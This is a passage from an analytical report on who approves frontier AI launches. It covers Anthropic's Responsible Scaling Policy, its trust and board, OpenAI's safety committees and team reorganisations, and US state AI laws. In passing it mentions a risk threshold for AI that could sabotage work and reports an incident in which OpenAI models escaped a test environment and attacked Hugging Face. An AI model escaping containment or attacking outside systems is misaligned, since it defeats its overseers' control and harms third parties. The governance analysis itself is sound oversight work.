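Another gap is that Risk Reports do not accompany each launch. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis of the new model's risks. For a model that only its own staff use, it must do so within 30 days of finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The approval steps above apply to Risk Reports, and the policy doesn't explicitly extend them to these interim analyses. The next Risk Report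 must review any internal deployments that no earlier report covered, and discuss how Anthropic decided on them and whether those decisions still look reasonable. This review is useful, but it comes several months too late to prevent a deployment.

The malware case fits the policy badly. Two of Anthropic's four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one covers AI that automates research. None covers help with ordinary malware, although a severe enough cyberattack could presumably count as catastrophic. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes how the company handles cyber risks, based on the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Before release, a specialist group called the Frontier Red Team analyses how useful each model would be to cyberattackers. Anthropic then decides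 case by case whether to delay, restrict or withhold the model, and a safety and risk committee of the board helps with oversight. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The officer's general duty to approve deployments may fill that gap, if Anthropic considers a malware risk relevant to the policy.

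### When the argument depends on rivals

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic abandoned that commitment when it completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it lets them set the pace and can no longer do safety research on the best models.

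Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. In the second, every competitor with such a model can show strong protections that Anthropic has not yet matched. It may also pause in other circumstances, but that is a matter of judgement, so it matters more who makes the decision. An officer who wanted a pause could point to a rule requiring one under the 2023 policy, but now has to win an argument about what a pause would achieve.

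Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that a launch adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the policy says the chief executive and the officer can't approve the Risk Report without explicit approval from both the board and the trust. When Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on this argument, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the conclusion, and list what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

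This resembles an excuse Thompson rejects, that someone else would have done it anyway. Anthropic's version can be more than an excuse, because a pause by one company might make things worse. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, so it makes sense to require approval from people who don't run the company day to day.

It is difficult to decide when the comparison with rivals plays a "major role". The officer has the power to interpret the policy, which doesn't assign this question to the board or the trust. She and the chief executive could therefore conclude that the comparison was a minor consideration and make the decision themselves. The board and trust would receive the report soon afterwards and could object, but by then the model might be on sale.

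### An officer with two jobs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about models, proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, makes sure that the work has enough resources, and receives complaints that Anthropic has broken the policy. In the terms used by Campos and colleagues, the role combines a risk owner with a chief risk officer, because the officer makes the decision with the chief executive and also oversees the process that produced it.

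The policy does not name the officer or restrict the officer's other work. Both people known to have held the post also held senior technical jobs. The trade site AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post when Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. His predecessor, Sam McCandlish, also a co-founder, stayed on as chief technology officer.

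Schuett gives both job titles as examples of an executive who owns the risk. If Kaplan still holds both posts, he is responsible for research and also approves the assessment of what that research has produced. Campos and colleagues warn against this conflict, and the EU's Code of Practice discourages it too. Anthropic could satisfy the code by giving the monitoring to someone else, but the Responsible Scaling Officer would then be a risk owner who needs an overseer.

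Share ownership adds a conflict of interest at Anthropic, because an officer who is also a founder would gain a great deal from successful launches. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because a founder who cares about the causes they give to still wants the shares to rise.

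There is still a good case for this arrangement. Responsible-AI staff without status told researchers that product teams could ignore them, and nobody at Anthropic can easily ignore a founder. A chief science officer also understands the test results and could notice an optimistic assumption that a career risk manager would miss. He is probably well placed to improve the assessment, but not to judge whether his own department should stop. Anthropic could keep most of the benefit by making him the owner in name as well as in practice, and having somebody with no research to defend handle complaints, interpret the policy and write the challenge.

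### Complaints about the officer

Some of this separation already exists for complaints. Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names, and must be able to choose between the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

When an employee makes a report, Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and document the findings. The board is told about all reports every quarter, whether or not the investigators found anything. If they confirm a breach that involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticising a company, to discourage current or former staff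 from raising safety concerns in public.

This is better protection than most of the ethics staff in the interview studies seem to have had. Under the policy, complaints about the officer go to a director, but oddly there is no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the same decisions. An employee who thinks the chief executive pressed the officer to sign may have to complain to the officer or to another executive who reports to the chief executive. A separate complaints policy, which Anthropic revised in early 2026, added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

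Complaints depend on what employees know. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to read the complete Risk Report. Anthropic now promises the complete version to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal deletions to the rest, citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Both reasons are reasonable, but fewer people can now notice when an argument in the report depends on something false.

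### Who checks that Anthropic follows the policy

About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Gomez and colleagues found little sign of such checks at AI developers in 2025, so this is a real step towards assurance. But the review covers only procedure, so it could confirm that the right two people signed at the right time without assessing whether they should have signed.

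Outside reviewers of the Risk Report itself see a nearly complete version and publish their view of its reasoning, including any disagreements. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and the trust must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer. But the policy requires such a review only when a report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand a review of any report. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, starting within a week of the board receiving the report, so the decision doesn't have to wait for them.

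Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of part of the risk assessment. Claude may well find errors, but it is not an independent reviewer in any ordinary sense, because Anthropic built and trained it.

The policy sets no penalty for a decision-maker who breaks it. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed several small breaches of its first policy, such as finishing one round of tests three days late and leaving out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these posed minimal risk and, in the new version, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The lateness probably did no harm, and Anthropic deserves credit for admitting it. But in Rosenbacke and colleagues' terms, the episode shows answerability. Anthropic explained what had happened and changed the rule, but reported no consequences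 for anyone.

The chief executive and the officer also propose any changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened oversight, such as giving the trust new powers over outside review, while others loosened it.

### Who can overrule the trust and the board

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. The trust's main power is over the board, because it holds a special share that generally lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold another special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters.

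According to Lichtenberg, if the founders can't reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date.

The trust has only limited control over one of its four seats. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays a TechCrunch report that this seat is "designated". If the trust picks a new director for it, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote. This matters because the trust's majority is only one seat. If the trust tried to replace the designated director for repeatedly siding with management, and employees voted to keep him, he and the founders' three directors would outnumber the trust's other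 three.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz may have this in mind when he concludes, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees back them. Employees could also restrain the founders, since many joined because they worry about AI. But most of them presumably own shares or hope to, so they are not neutral on decisions that cost the company money.

The original design also protected ordinary investors from the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a safeguard that depended on a supermajority of shareholders, which had to be larger as the technology became more powerful. In early October 2026, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust without its consent, and presumed that any such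 power was in the trust agreement, which was then private. Anthropic has since filed an agreement publicly. Sharma points out that outside investors would find it hard to enforce the trust's terms under this agreement. An investor or group must have held at least 10% of a defined class of votes for a year before suing, and must keep that much until the lawsuit ends. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the terms.

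The power to elect a director also has no effect while the seat is empty. According to loops, in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, and the other three directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and one chosen by an investor. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. He could therefore have decided a launch if the board had split evenly, even though the trust was supposed to have the majority.

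The trustees are distinguished mainly for work outside AI. Lichtenberg lists the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one place vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That may be enough to judge whether management has been candid, but the trustees will need advice to judge whether an argument about rivals' risks is sound, and much of what they know comes from company briefings.

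Anthropic's legal form gives directors more room to put safety first, but doesn't oblige them to. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Experts told the Associated Press that this leaves the company wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

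Sharma suggests that the finance chief work out that cost before every launch by modeling a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue and the promises to customers that the company would break. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand but has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power. It can survive a delay, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. But its spending commitments still give every executive a reason to keep delays short.

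### OpenAI: one signature and a committee that can halt

OpenAI's framework covers the malware case more directly, because its April 2025 version treats cybersecurity as one of its main risk categories. Stokel-Walker describes the decision chain as it stood in November 2026. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. For the leaky filters, it might recommend offering the model only to vetted customers. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, without needing a second executive's signature.

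OpenAI therefore has a named owner for the final decision, as Rosenbacke and colleagues want. Their objection to committees doesn't apply to the Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. The group's advice depends on evidence from safety teams that now report to Mia Glaese, who also runs research, so the group may receive a doubtful test result along with the research department's interpretation of it.

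The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, sits above Altman. The foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, a memorandum with California's attorney general gave the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trust has no comparable written power over an ordinary launch and would have to work through the directors it elects.

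The committee's independence is harder to assess. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made exceptions for Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board without a vote.

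Having a legal power also doesn't guarantee being able to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within four days after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. An independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so it did not test a safety veto. But a committee that halted a launch worth billions might well face the same opposition.

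| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal specialists, with comments from colleagues and usually from outsiders | Safety teams, with review by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Who recommends | The specialists, through the draft Risk Report | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or his delegate |
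| Who can overrule | The board and the trust, if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks; otherwise the board, through its power over management | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release |
| Who hears complaints | The officer or another executive; a director if the complaint is about the officer | Recipients under a separate policy on raising concerns |
| What reaches the board | Each approved Risk Report with the decision and internal comments, and a quarterly update on complaints | Decisions and reports that its safety committee asks to see |

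Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs advance approval from anyone outside management for most launches. Anthropic's system is better at getting information to the board without the board having to ask, while OpenAI's is clearer about who could stop a release. A company could combine the two by automatically sending every assessment to a committee with the written power to halt a release.

### The other large developers

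The Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 gave less detail about who decides. Microsoft's was the clearest of the four and gave the final decision on a high-risk model to executive officers or their delegates. Google DeepMind's left it to "appropriate" corporate governance bodies, without identifying an individual. xAI wrote only that it intended to assign risk owners, and Meta's framework did not explicitly designate any.

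Companies revise these documents often, and a large company may allocate responsibility precisely in unpublished documents. Google and Microsoft have had internal auditors and formal approval procedures for many years. The published frameworks suggest that an outsider who wants an explanation for a launch would not know whom to ask, but they are poor evidence that nobody at these companies is responsible for the risk.

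### What the law requires

Developers wrote the first safety frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then borrowed from them. GovAI lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the laws that such frameworks helped shape. Edelman found a similar sequence in employment law.

| Rule | What it requires on responsibility | Person, function or description |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Clear responsibility for owning, monitoring, overseeing and assuring severe risks | Functions, with job titles only as examples |
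| California, SB 53 | A published framework that covers the developer's internal governance | Description |
| New York, RAISE Act | A published framework, along similar lines | Mainly description |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A framework and an annual independent audit | Description, plus an outside assurance function |

The EU code has the most demanding requirements on organisational structure. A developer that signs it must define who does what at every level of the organisation and describe that allocation in the framework it gives to the European regulator, but can still choose which executive fills each role. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

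California's law, in force since January 2026, doesn't require a chief risk officer or a named person who approves launches. It does require large developers to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director whom an employee accuses of wrongdoing doesn't receive that report. This exclusion would apply to a complaint against a chief executive, which Anthropic's main policy doesn't cover.

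New York came closer to requiring a responsible person. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers designate senior staff to ensure compliance, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the law much nearer to California's. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the news site The Paypers. Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer followed its procedure for approving launches if the developer wrote that procedure down in enough detail.

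None of these rules lets a regulator fine a named manager personally, as Britain's regime for banks does. California's SB 53 comes closest, though indirectly, because it requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer's framework said "the chief executive and the safety officer must both approve every launch", the developer would break the law by launching with only one approval. But Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the policy's two-signature rule is not necessarily a breach of the law. The obligation may also discourage precision, because a company's lawyers have good reason to prefer "appropriate governance" to naming the two people who have to sign.

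## Histories of safety posts at AI labs

Written rules about who approves a launch help only if people stay in their jobs long enough to use them. The history of safety posts is best documented at OpenAI, because several of its safety leaders publicly explained why they resigned and journalists have followed its reorganisations closely.

### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. According to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), the company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with three teams. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, and Preparedness tested models for severe dangers. Superalignment researched how to get AI systems that are more capable than people to act as people intend.

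OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but Obsolete cites a report that the team never received it. The team's two leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. Leike complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining researchers into other research groups. Eleven days after Goldman and Kahn's article, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) described a new board committee on safety.

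Some of the researchers who moved later left OpenAI. John Schulman, who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. That month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a critic of the company, told Fortune (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record.

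In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. Business Insider reported that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, had resigned to gain more independence and freedom to publish, and that OpenAI reassigned the team's members across the company. Brundage said the team's economic research would go to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, but Fortune (2024) noted that he did not specify where the other staff would go.

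A team called Mission Alignment started at about the same time and lasted 16 months. In February 2026, OpenAI closed it and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* puts the rest of the team at six or seven people. A spokesperson said these members were doing similar work elsewhere, but couldn't say exactly where, and described the closure as a routine reorganisation. Achiam resigned from OpenAI in July. Mission Alignment began about five months after Superalignment closed and was too small to be much of a replacement for it, though Gizmodo suggests it was Superalignment's successor.

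| Team or post | Led by | What happened | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Closed in May 2024 | Other research groups |
| AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage | Closed in October 2024 | Economic research to the chief economist, the rest across the company |
| Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam | Closed in February 2026 | Other teams, which OpenAI did not identify |
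| Head of Preparedness | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Scandinaro left the post around the end of July 2026 | Separate leads for each kind of risk |
| Head of safety systems | Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke, Saachi Jain | Still exists, under the VP of Research and Safety | Stayed with the post |

OpenAI said in general terms that the closed teams' work would continue. Outsiders can trace only the economic research, the part least concerned with dangerous models, to a named person. The other researchers may well have continued their projects, and some may have had more influence in their new teams, but once they had moved, outsiders could not easily check.

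### Three heads of Preparedness

The head of Preparedness post has changed hands more often than OpenAI's other senior safety posts. MIT professor Aleksander Mądry held it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was "the only person in there with a safety-focused role who was empowered". This is one person's opinion, but it suggests Mądry's influence didn't come with the title.

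Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July, at first sharing oversight with Lilian Weng, according to Tech Digest. He left the post around March 2025 to become what he called an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare, and later moved to recruiting. OpenAI did not announce Mądry's reassignment or Candela's departure. Journalists learned about the departure from Candela's LinkedIn page.

The post then seems to have been empty for about ten months. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised it in December 2025 at $555,000 a year plus shares, and that Sam Altman warned applicants the job would be stressful. The job would cover harms ranging from cyberattacks to damage to users' mental health. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, according to *OpenAI poached its new safety executive from Anthropic*. He held the post for about five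 months.

The three heads therefore served roughly 20 months in total, while IMD puts the average for a single chief digital officer at 31 months. The salary suggests that OpenAI wanted somebody senior, and Ellul and Yerramilli treat a risk officer's pay as a sign of her standing. But five months gives a newcomer very little time to learn which test results to distrust and which colleagues will listen.

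The head of safety systems was a steadier post. Heidecke had worked at OpenAI since 2021, starting as a safety analyst, when he succeeded Weng in 2024, and he held the post for about two years. Other safety staff left sooner or without an obvious successor. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research related to mental health, announced her departure in November 2025. Chloé Bakalar, reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, left within a year of starting, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*.

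Frequent changes also make it harder for employees to know who is responsible. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. The intern in Ali's study who had three bosses in three months had a similar experience.

### What happened in July and August 2026

In July 2026, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganisation. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who already led alignment research. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent replacement. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* described this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its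 safety organisation under a research leader. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that Scandinaro was still head of Preparedness.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had given senior staff in existing teams responsibility for subjects such as biological and cyber risks.

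An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and said it understood that Scandinaro's departure from the post was the only change to the team. TNW kept its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but added the denial at the top and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

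According to both accounts, senior staff lead the work on each kind of risk, and Scandinaro no longer leads all of it. He now studies the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI still assesses severe risks in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether the people doing this still form a team called Preparedness.

That disagreement matters less than the headlines made it seem. An OpenAI spokesperson had already told Obsolete in April 2025 that preparedness work was "distributed across multiple teams", and nobody then reported that the Preparedness team had closed. Since then, the team may have consisted mainly of a shared name, a framework and, for five months, a leader. If so, the work had continued, as OpenAI said, but without a separate team with its own head, as the Financial Times reported.

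The reorganisation may have shortened one chain of command. When OpenAI advertised for a head of Preparedness, the post was part of Safety Systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A specialist in biological risks who used to report to the head of Preparedness would therefore now report directly to Jain, the head of safety. The specialist would have easier access to Jain but would lose a senior colleague whose whole job was to think about severe risks.

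Jain was the interim head of safety systems in July, but in August the spokesperson called her the head of safety. OpenAI may have made her appointment permanent, or the spokesperson may have shortened her title. The difference matters because an interim head who hopes to keep the job has a reason not to annoy the person she reports to, who is also responsible for research.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. The foundation believes that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen its governance. His appointment gives it a well-informed critic, but a director can't do the daily work of a head of Preparedness.

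### Why put safety inside research?

Chen wanted the July merger to give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. He told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

The interview studies support part of this. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined a product team at the design stage, before changes became expensive. TNW also points out that colleagues can file warnings with a central risk team and then forget them. The engineer who trained a model may know that it scored poorly on a malware test because the test was badly written, and a tester who works next to her is more likely to hear about it.

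Chen's argument explains why safety staff should work closely with researchers, but it doesn't explain why the same executive should be in charge of both. OpenAI could have moved testers' desks next to those of research engineers, invited them to planning meetings and given them access to unfinished models while keeping a separate safety chief. Critics of the merger argued in TNW in July that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, Glaese reports to Chen. If so, a safety warning sent by the normal route has to pass two research executives before it reaches Altman.

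Having a single executive does make disputes easier to settle. If the safety team wants three more weeks of tests and the research team wants to start the next training run on the same computers, Glaese can decide without a negotiation between departments. She may decide in favour of safety, which she has worked on for years. But people outside her department might not learn of the conflict.

The other criticism is that, since the changes to Preparedness at the end of July, no single team can see all the risk findings together. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a new model gives real help with malware, but only to skilled users, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can work unsupervised for several days and repair its own mistakes. Neither result alone might be enough to justify a delay, but somebody has to compare them before the launch, because together they could mean that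 an unskilled criminal can leave the skilled work to the model.

Jain could do this, since both leads report to her, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. The Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal chaired in early 2025, could also do it. Its chair is due to change every year, which the spokesperson told Obsolete would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. A planned annual change is probably less disruptive than a leader's resignation, but it makes it more useful to have a head of Preparedness who stays long enough to remember earlier decisions.

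OpenAI's preparations for selling shares to the public suggest that it also wanted to save money. TNW reports that the company described the changes to Preparedness as streamlining, and Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Saving money is compatible with integrating safety into research, but if integration was the main aim, about as many people should be working on severe risks as before. Gizmodo mocked the turnover but conceded that it had no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to speed up launches. It also conceded that safety work may keep moving because the industry is still immature.

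### Has the duty lapsed?

The five checks on absorption help here because they don't depend on whether a team kept its name.

| Check | What is known | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Jain leads safety, under Glaese | Who leads the work on each kind of risk |
| Authority to stop work | Altman or his delegate decides on releases, and the foundation's committee can halt them | Whether Jain or a subject lead can pause a training run or a test |
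| Staff and budget | The work has leaders for at least three kinds of risk | How many people and how much computing power they have, and whether either has fallen |
| Direct line to the board | A committee of directors oversees safety | Whether Jain can approach it without going through Glaese |
| Written record | OpenAI publishes test results for its major models | Who objected before a launch and how the decision-maker answered |

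OpenAI passes the first check at the top of the safety organisation. The other checks can't be settled from public evidence, though some are more uncertain than others. In early August, OpenAI slowed development of a model because the model could carry out cyberattacks, so somebody could still stop work after the reorganisation. The company has not said who made that decision.

Staffing is harder to judge because the press reports conflict. TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, while Engadget referred to "staff cuts". The Superalignment team's experience with computing power is a good reason to ask what resources a team actually receives.

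OpenAI's safety staff once had a clearer line to the board. When the company set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Mądry, the head of Preparedness, and Weng, the head of safety systems, served on it with directors. Altman was also a member, even though he was someone they might want to complain about. OpenAI later removed him and limited membership to directors. The committee is now better able to challenge management, but it hears from safety staff only if someone arranges it.

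The arrangement before July would not have scored much better. OpenAI had a named head of Preparedness for only five of the preceding 16 months, and that person's power to stop a launch was no clearer then. Since July, OpenAI has mainly lost a well-paid specialist whom colleagues, journalists and regulators could ask about severe risks. That loss matters, but the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped doing the work, and certainly not that the work has become routine.

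### Microsoft, Meta and Google

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules on the subject, but closed a team that helped product staff follow them. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team, which had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in late 2022. Former members said product teams often didn't know how to apply the company's principles, and that their own job had been to show them. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across the company.

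The closure removed people who did the practical safety work but left the company's oversight in place. With Preparedness, the specialists stayed and their leader moved. Microsoft may have lost more, because a rule is of little use to an engineer who doesn't understand how it applies to her product. Counting executive posts would not have revealed the loss, since Natasha Crampton, who had led the Office of Responsible AI since 2019, was still Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer.

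Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The Information reported that most members moved to the group building generative AI products and others to the group responsible for AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. Like OpenAI's merger, the move put specialists closer to the people building the models, but also under managers with products to launch. It is hard to defend as a transfer of responsibility to line managers, because Meta's published framework for severe risks names no risk owners.

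Google divided the work differently. In early 2024 it split up its Responsible Innovation team, which had reviewed projects against the company's AI principles, and moved many of the reviewers to its central trust and safety organisation. That April, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams of responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models, much the same reason Chen gave two years later. But Google put other responsibility staff, including some who tested products, in the central organisation. On paper this is the better design, because researchers work next to the engineers while at least some of the checking happens elsewhere. Its success still depends on whether the central organisation can delay a launch that Google DeepMind wants.

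As far as outsiders can tell, all of these companies kept some staff on safety work. They mostly moved specialists towards product development and kept a smaller central group to set rules or review launches. That can be a sensible way to separate doing the work from overseeing it, but a company that wanted less interference with its launches would make the same change and describe it in the same way.

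### A post that has lasted

Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who doesn't work for OpenAI's management, has had the longest tenure in a senior safety post at the company in recent years. He became chair of its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024 and still held the post in November 2026. In that time, two heads of Preparedness and two heads of safety systems left their posts. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, suggested that Kolter's role might be one of the most important in the technology industry.

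Of the five staff members who joined the committee in May 2024, only the head of security and the chief scientist were still in the same or similar jobs by April 2025. Kolter's position is more secure, partly because he sits on the foundation's board and so isn't affected by a reorganisation of the research department. The committee's powers are also part of OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, so management could not simply let them pass to another team.

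Legal backing seems to have protected this post, as it probably protects chief financial officers, but a post can also last because it causes executives little trouble. Kolter's two years in the role show that OpenAI can keep a safety post filled when the holder doesn't depend on the executives he oversees, but they are much weaker evidence of how often he has changed what those executives do.

### What makes the news

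Histories like these exaggerate instability because journalists write about people who leave, and rarely about a head of safety who stays for six years and works well with the head of research. OpenAI also gets far more coverage than most developers, so its record may look worse than that of a company whose safety staff left quietly under non-disclosure agreements.

Errors then spread through the records researchers might use to count closures. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports the end of the Preparedness team as fact. Even careful readers would get different totals from different articles. TNW's August story calls Preparedness the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, omitting Mission Alignment, which TNW had included in July. Calcalist lists AGI Readiness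 and Mission Alignment as predecessors of Preparedness, but Preparedness is older than Mission Alignment and existed alongside both.

The same bias affects how people remember the creation of posts. In 2023, news coverage presented OpenAI's new Preparedness and Superalignment teams as the break-up of its trust and safety division. Three years later, it presented the possible loss of Preparedness as a retreat from safety. An annual count of every safety post at each developer, like Weinreb Group's count of sustainability chiefs, would show how many posts survived as well as how many closed. It would work best if it also recorded whom each person reported to, because Heidecke's old post would otherwise appear unchanged in 2026.

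## Records of safety decisions: who made the call

The careers of safety leaders show who held a post, but not whether the post changed what the company did. Records of decisions are better evidence if they identify the risk, who assessed it and who decided what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about some of their decisions to judge this roughly, although they usually explain why they acted and rarely say who argued for or against the decision.

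### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its specialists had tested whether the model could help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They had not established that it could, but Anthropic no longer felt able to make a good case that the risk was low. Under its policy, that was enough to require a stricter level of protection, ASL-3. The policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

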